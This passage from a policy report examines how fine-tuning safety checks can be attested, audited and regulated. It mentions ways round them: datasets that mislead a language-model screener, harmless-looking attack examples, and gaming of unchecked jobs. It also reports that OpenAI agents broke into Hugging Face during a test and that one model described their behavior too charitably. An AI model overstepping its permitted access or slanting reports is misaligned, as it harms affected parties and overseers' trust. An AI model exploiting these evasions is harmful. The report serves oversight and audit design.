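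Attestation is still useful despite these attacks, because forging a record would take deliberate fraud with special equipment. Without attestation, a provider can skip a check through a software fault or a manager's quiet decision. A TEE would expose most such accidents and shortcuts, even if the provider could break it with effort.

The design also assumes that the provider trains on the same file it screened. But it could screen one version of a dataset and train on another, perhaps by mistake after a customer replaces a file. AFTUNE could help because it checks that training used the data with the agreed fingerprint. An auditor would have to choose the blocks to check, since the customer may have no reason to.

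Finally, the screening program must resist manipulation by the data it reads. If a language model did the screening and instructions planted in a dataset misled it, the TEE would still sign a record that the program ran as written, even though the verdict was wrong.

### Why a check can run every time and still fail

An attestation does not show how well the program it covers works. Jin, Duan and colleagues state that their system should not be advertised as proof of safety. In their tests, the safety filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in a standard dataset, and 41% of its alarms were false. Attestations could have proved that the filter ran every time, even though it missed almost half of the unsafe content.

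A screening program that checks each example separately would approve the published attacks whose examples each look harmless, and its approval would carry a valid signature. Publishing the program's code instead of a cryptographic commitment to it would help attackers, who could test datasets on their own copy until one passed.

Proof that a check runs on every job may also do little to raise the share of attacks it stops. Suppose a check catches 56% of the attacks it is run on, and the provider runs it on 99% of jobs. If attacks are spread evenly among the jobs, the check stops about 55% of them (0.99 × 56%). Running it on every job would stop only about one more attack in every 180. The gain would be much larger if attackers knew how to get their jobs into the unchecked 1%.

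Attestation is more valuable when someone has already measured how well the check works. Suppose an auditor submits several hundred adversarial and harmless jobs and finds that version 12 of a provider's screening catches 56% of the adversarial jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Without attestation, these rates describe only the auditor's own jobs. Attestation allows the public log to show that version 12 also screened everyone else's jobs that month, and the date when version 13 replaced it and the auditor's figures stopped applying.

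## Who can audit the safeguards, and on what terms?

Even with a perfect log, someone has to measure how well the checks work. As of December 2026, outside auditors usually depend on the provider's goodwill. The provider may be able to close their accounts, choose their questions or remove parts of their reports. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models, though the public would see little of what it receives.

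### Six ways in

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route. Individual contracts differ.

| Route | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Who controls publication | Has it covered hosted fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research under ordinary terms | The researcher, within the provider's usage rules | The researcher, sometimes with free credits | The researcher | Yes, in most published attacks |
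| Bug bounty | The provider | The provider, if it accepts the report | Usually the provider, at least for a time | Yes, in ServiceNow's report to OpenAI |
| Commissioned red team | The provider, or both sides by agreement | Usually the provider | Both sides by agreement | Few public details |
| Certification | The provider, within the standard's rules | The provider | The provider shares the report with customers | Possibly, as part of a wider audit |
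| Government institute | The institute, or both sides by agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within any agreement | Yes, in the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on OpenAI's service |
| Legally required audit | The law and the regulator | Usually the provider | The regulator and the provider | Partly, under the EU's code of practice |

Most of the public evidence about fine-tuning safeguards comes from researchers who used the services much as ordinary customers do. They can investigate and publish things a provider might not welcome, but their access is insecure. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six AI developers and found that researchers who test a model's safety risk losing their accounts. Few of the developers had an adequate appeals process. Many let researchers fine-tune models, but researchers often could not study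 the filters around those models.

Free credits do not solve this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering researchers about $1,000 in credits in July 2025, under their standard usage policies. If such credits covered fine-tuning, $1,000 would pay for more than 3,000 small test jobs at the GPT-4.1 mini price used earlier, but the researcher would still need permission to upload prohibited data.

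A bug bounty pays researchers for working attacks. OpenAI, for example, paid ServiceNow's researchers for an attack and let them publish it. A bounty can therefore help disprove a claim that a safeguard stops every attack, but it isn't designed to measure a detection rate, because it doesn't pay for reports of datasets the service blocked.

A commissioned team can run those 300 jobs with the provider's permission and report every result, but the provider helps decide what the team looks at. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers mostly brought in outside testers for risks that were already internal priorities. For example, Thinking Machines had four organizations test Inkling before its release, but the tests it describes concern the model's abilities, not the checks on Tinker customers' jobs.

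Government institutes don't need the provider's money, and the UK AI Security Institute has published some of the strongest evidence about fine-tuning services. But an institute without legal powers has to negotiate with the provider for access to anything an ordinary customer can't see.

### What a certificate attests

Large companies often ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to 12 months. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. A certificate shows that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work.

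Suppose a provider's SOC 2 audit includes the control "Every fine-tuned model completes a safety evaluation before release." A Type II auditor would pick some models and check for a record of each one's evaluation. If the records were complete, the auditor could report that the control operated as described. The auditor would not normally try to build an adversarial fine-tune that passes the evaluation.

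Such a report is good evidence that a check exists and runs, which is hard to establish with test jobs, but not that the check withstands attack. The report may not cover fine-tuning at all, since a company can obtain a SOC 2 report for its cloud service without listing any control over fine-tuned models. A customer can find out what the auditor examined only from the full report, not from the certificate or logo.

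The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are closer to what a fine-tuning audit needs. The alliance is an industry body that publishes security standards. Its guidelines tell auditors to:

- get a complete list of the models that the company developed or modified during the period, including fine-tuned ones
- compare the list with training logs and deployment records to find missing models
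- choose a representative sample and confirm that each model underwent adversarial testing before release
- check that the company fixed the problems it found

The second step is especially useful because a provider could otherwise leave an untested model off the list. The guidelines do not specify whether the list should include models that customers fine-tune. An auditor who counted only the provider's own models could follow the guidelines without examining any customer's fine-tuning job.

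Sample size also matters. If an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen models and finds a completed test for each, up to 11% of all the models could still lack one, according to the formula used earlier for test jobs.

The guidelines also set no minimum detection rate. A provider could run adversarial tests, record that its check missed many attacks, make some improvements and still satisfy the auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance treats SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports as evidence for its own audits, so several certificates may rest on the same work.

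### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit. Independent experts would verify a company's safety claims using information the public can't see, then publish their conclusions. Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4, which indicates how much confidence to place in those conclusions.

The proposal is general, but it can be applied to a single claim about fine-tuning: "No customer can use a fine-tuned model until it has passed our safety tests."

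| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, with the option to switch off filters; some internal documents | Submit test jobs and compare the results with the company's description | The company may have left out exemptions for some customers |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of training and test logs; interviews; records of past incidents | Choose 300 released models at random, look for a completed test for each, and repeat some of the tests | The logs may be incomplete |
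| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Match every released model and saved copy to a test, and review every exemption | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Confirm that the service runs only models with a signed test record, and search for a hidden second service | The company may use a method that nobody has thought of |

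In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider released 9,000 models in three months, 60 of them without a completed test. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled 300 models would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 60. An AAL-3 auditor would find all 60 by comparing the complete lists, if the lists were accurate.

With the option to switch off filters at AAL-1, auditors could tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, which ordinary testers struggle to do. If the model still refuses harmful requests with the filters off, the refusal is its own. The provider would have to extend this option to fine-tuned models, and the proposal does not specifically provide for that.

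Compute accounting, one of the methods for AAL-3, suits fine-tuning poorly. It tracks how a company uses its processors to find undisclosed training runs. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor rules out hidden runs above an agreed size. A small fine-tuning job might use 60,000 tokens, compared with trillions for the base model, so it would fall far below any practical threshold. The auditor would do better to compare the job logs with customers' bills.

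A high assurance level, like an attestation, does not mean that the safeguard is good, because an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that every model passed a test that most attackers can beat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best available. Many models that customers can fine-tune are older than that. GPT-4.1, for example, was already on the market by July 2025. An AAL-1 audit of a company's newest model could therefore leave out its fine-tuning service. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, which they call "portfolio blindness", and list fine-tunes for specific customers among the systems an auditor might miss. All of a company's activities are in scope by default only at AAL-3.

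By one very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could each cost several million dollars a year. These figures are for broad audits, and checking one claim about fine-tuning should cost much less. Test jobs are cheap, so most of the money would go to skilled staff.

Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Some contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit if the proposal were widely adopted. This is a reason to want other experts' views on the costs and the levels, though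 it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Negotiated access: METR at OpenAI

A 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, shows how access can work in practice. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and the terms on which METR studied them. The case did not involve fine-tuning customers, but a provider could easily offer similar terms to auditors of a fine-tuning service.

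Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. An audit of fine-tuning checks on the same terms would omit the most important question, which is whether the checks work.

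OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 at list prices. It needed this to get through so much text in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably.

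OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' private reasoning, although METR's confidential version had over 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. This statement is valuable because readers couldn't otherwise tell how much was missing.

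METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected some decisions during drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, argued that a report on these terms should not be called independent, because METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the researchers back twice when the first data was inadequate.

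The original plan was for two days on site and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR described the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. METR checked the new set for completeness by choosing 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

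An auditor could use the same method on a fine-tuning service. They would choose 100 fine-tuned models at random from customers' bills and look for each one in the provider's log of safety tests. If several were missing, the log would be incomplete.

The terms would need one change, because a provider with OpenAI's rights in this case could delete an audit's main result, the detection rate, as non-public information. The contract should state in advance that the auditor may publish the detection rate, the false positive rate, the sample sizes and the dates, however bad the results are. The provider could keep the right to remove test prompts and the details of working attacks.

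METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a different arrangement from OpenAI's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies could then approve which private evidence METR disclosed. Because the four companies took part on similar terms, it's easier to notice when one is less open than the rest. Fine-tuning providers could agree to a similar joint exercise.

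### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator powers that no invited auditor has. The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that customers fine-tune. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must test these models, including with adversarial methods. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

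Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed some other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule.

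A customer who fine-tunes a model almost never takes on these duties. The Commission treats the customer as a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the customer would have to train on roughly 3.3 trillion, which would cost about $83 million at GPT-4.1's price. In practice, any duty to protect a fine-tuning service from misuse has to fall on the company behind the model.

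The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the clearest statement of what that company should do. The code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. Two passages in its chapter on safety and security bear directly on fine-tuning:

- Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure.
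- A "model" can include many versions, such as ones fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards.

Together, these passages make it hard for a provider that has signed the code to argue that fine-tuning attacks on a systemic-risk model are not its responsibility. But the code doesn't require dataset screening, a test of every customer's model or any particular detection rate. The provider chooses suitable safeguards and must justify them.

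The code also says providers must offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use this access to learn what a model could do if misused. It doesn't include a fine-tuning service's logs or permission to submit test jobs, so evaluators couldn't use it to check whether the service's safeguards work. Providers can withhold access if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model, which may exempt some of the smaller models that customers fine-tune.

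The code separately calls for outside evaluators to test models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions, one for similarly safe models and one for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Office could learn far more, because providers that sign the code must keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards and evaluations for at least 10 years and hand them over on request. The office could ask for the thresholds, error rates and exemptions that are missing from providers' public accounts. The public would get at most a summary, from which the provider can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

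### Which fine-tuning services the EU rules miss

The most immediate gap is timing. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. These include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were used in much of the published research. OpenAI plans to shut both down in January 2027, before it has to meet these duties for them.

It is also unclear who is responsible when a service fine-tunes another company's models, as Together AI does with Alibaba's Qwen models. The duties fall mainly on the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, so a hosting company could run weak checks without obviously violating those duties. But Alibaba has no control over how Together AI screens its customers' data.

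Even when one company does both jobs, hosted fine-tuning is hard to place in the Commission's categories. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A hosted job runs on the provider's machines but on the customer's behalf. The code's broad definition of a model suggests that the provider remains responsible. However, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

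Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a law firm built a product on a fine-tuned GPT model, a national authority would presumably supervise the product while the AI Office supervised OpenAI's model. After an incident, the two authorities would have to work together to find out whether the firm's data or OpenAI's checks were at fault.

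### What US law requires

US law offers outsiders less. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition of these incidents is narrow and centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting rule.

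A customer who removed a model's refusals would be unlikely to trigger a report unless someone then used the model to cause serious harm. By then, the report would be too late to help anyone test the safeguard. A published risk policy would not give outsiders the right to inspect the safeguard, even if it mentioned fine-tuning.

Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies, according to Goyal and colleagues. If one becomes law, its definitions will determine whether it covers fine-tuning. A requirement to audit only each company's most advanced model could miss a fine-tuning service that offers older models. The law would cover that service, even without mentioning it, if it required audits of how the company controls misuse of all its models.

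### Protecting people who test in good faith

Someone who submits prohibited data to see whether a service blocks it may be breaking the provider's rules. The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish testers who meet certain conditions. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers' existing safe harbors might be too weak to keep legal risk from discouraging research.

Providers that sign the EU code make a stronger promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for reporting flaws.

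A test with offensive but harmless data should meet these conditions, especially if the tester deletes any unsafe model that results. But the promise appears in the part of the code about evaluators the provider has selected for free access. A researcher with an ordinary account probably can't rely on it, even though they are the most likely to see the service as other customers do.

Under the code, a provider cannot delay publication of findings about a flaw for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This rule would have let OpenAI delay publication of ServiceNow's attack until about February 28, 2025, a week after it acknowledged the problem.

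Thirty business days may be too short to fix some weaknesses in fine-tuning services. For instance, an attack whose training examples each look harmless requires a different kind of check. But a provider could use the need for more time to delay publication repeatedly. It would be better for the researcher to publish on time the claim the attack disproved, the service it worked on and its success rate, and to withhold the data and method until the provider has had longer to respond.

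### Misuse, trade secrets and privacy

Providers can reasonably worry that attackers would abuse a safe harbor. Someone caught removing a model's safeguards could claim to have been testing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting only testers who follow established practices, partly so that harmful conduct still has legal consequences.

Requiring testers to announce each job would prevent this abuse, but it would also let the provider treat those jobs differently. If the provider instead authorized a set number of unannounced jobs, a cryptographic commitment could help tell testers from attackers. Before starting, the tester would give an independent body a fingerprint of each dataset and a plan for deleting unsafe models. If the provider then suspended the tester's account, the body could confirm which datasets were part of the test. An attacker could not register a dataset after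 getting caught. The body would still have to vet testers, since an attacker might register in advance.

Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to refuse white-box access than to refuse most of what a fine-tuning audit needs. Goyal and colleagues note that even black-box access can help someone copy a model or extract its training data, but every paying customer already has that access. Beyond that, an auditor would mostly need job counts, test verdicts, error rates and dates, which reveal little about how to build a competing model.

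Auditors also have ways to protect the secrets they do see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments that prevent leaks and stop the company from watching the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

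Customer privacy is the hardest objection to answer, even though an auditor can measure a good deal without opening customers' datasets. If an investigation requires a customer's data, as it might after a serious incident, the provider could ask the customer for consent. An attacker would refuse, so a regulator would need the legal power to obtain the data without consent.
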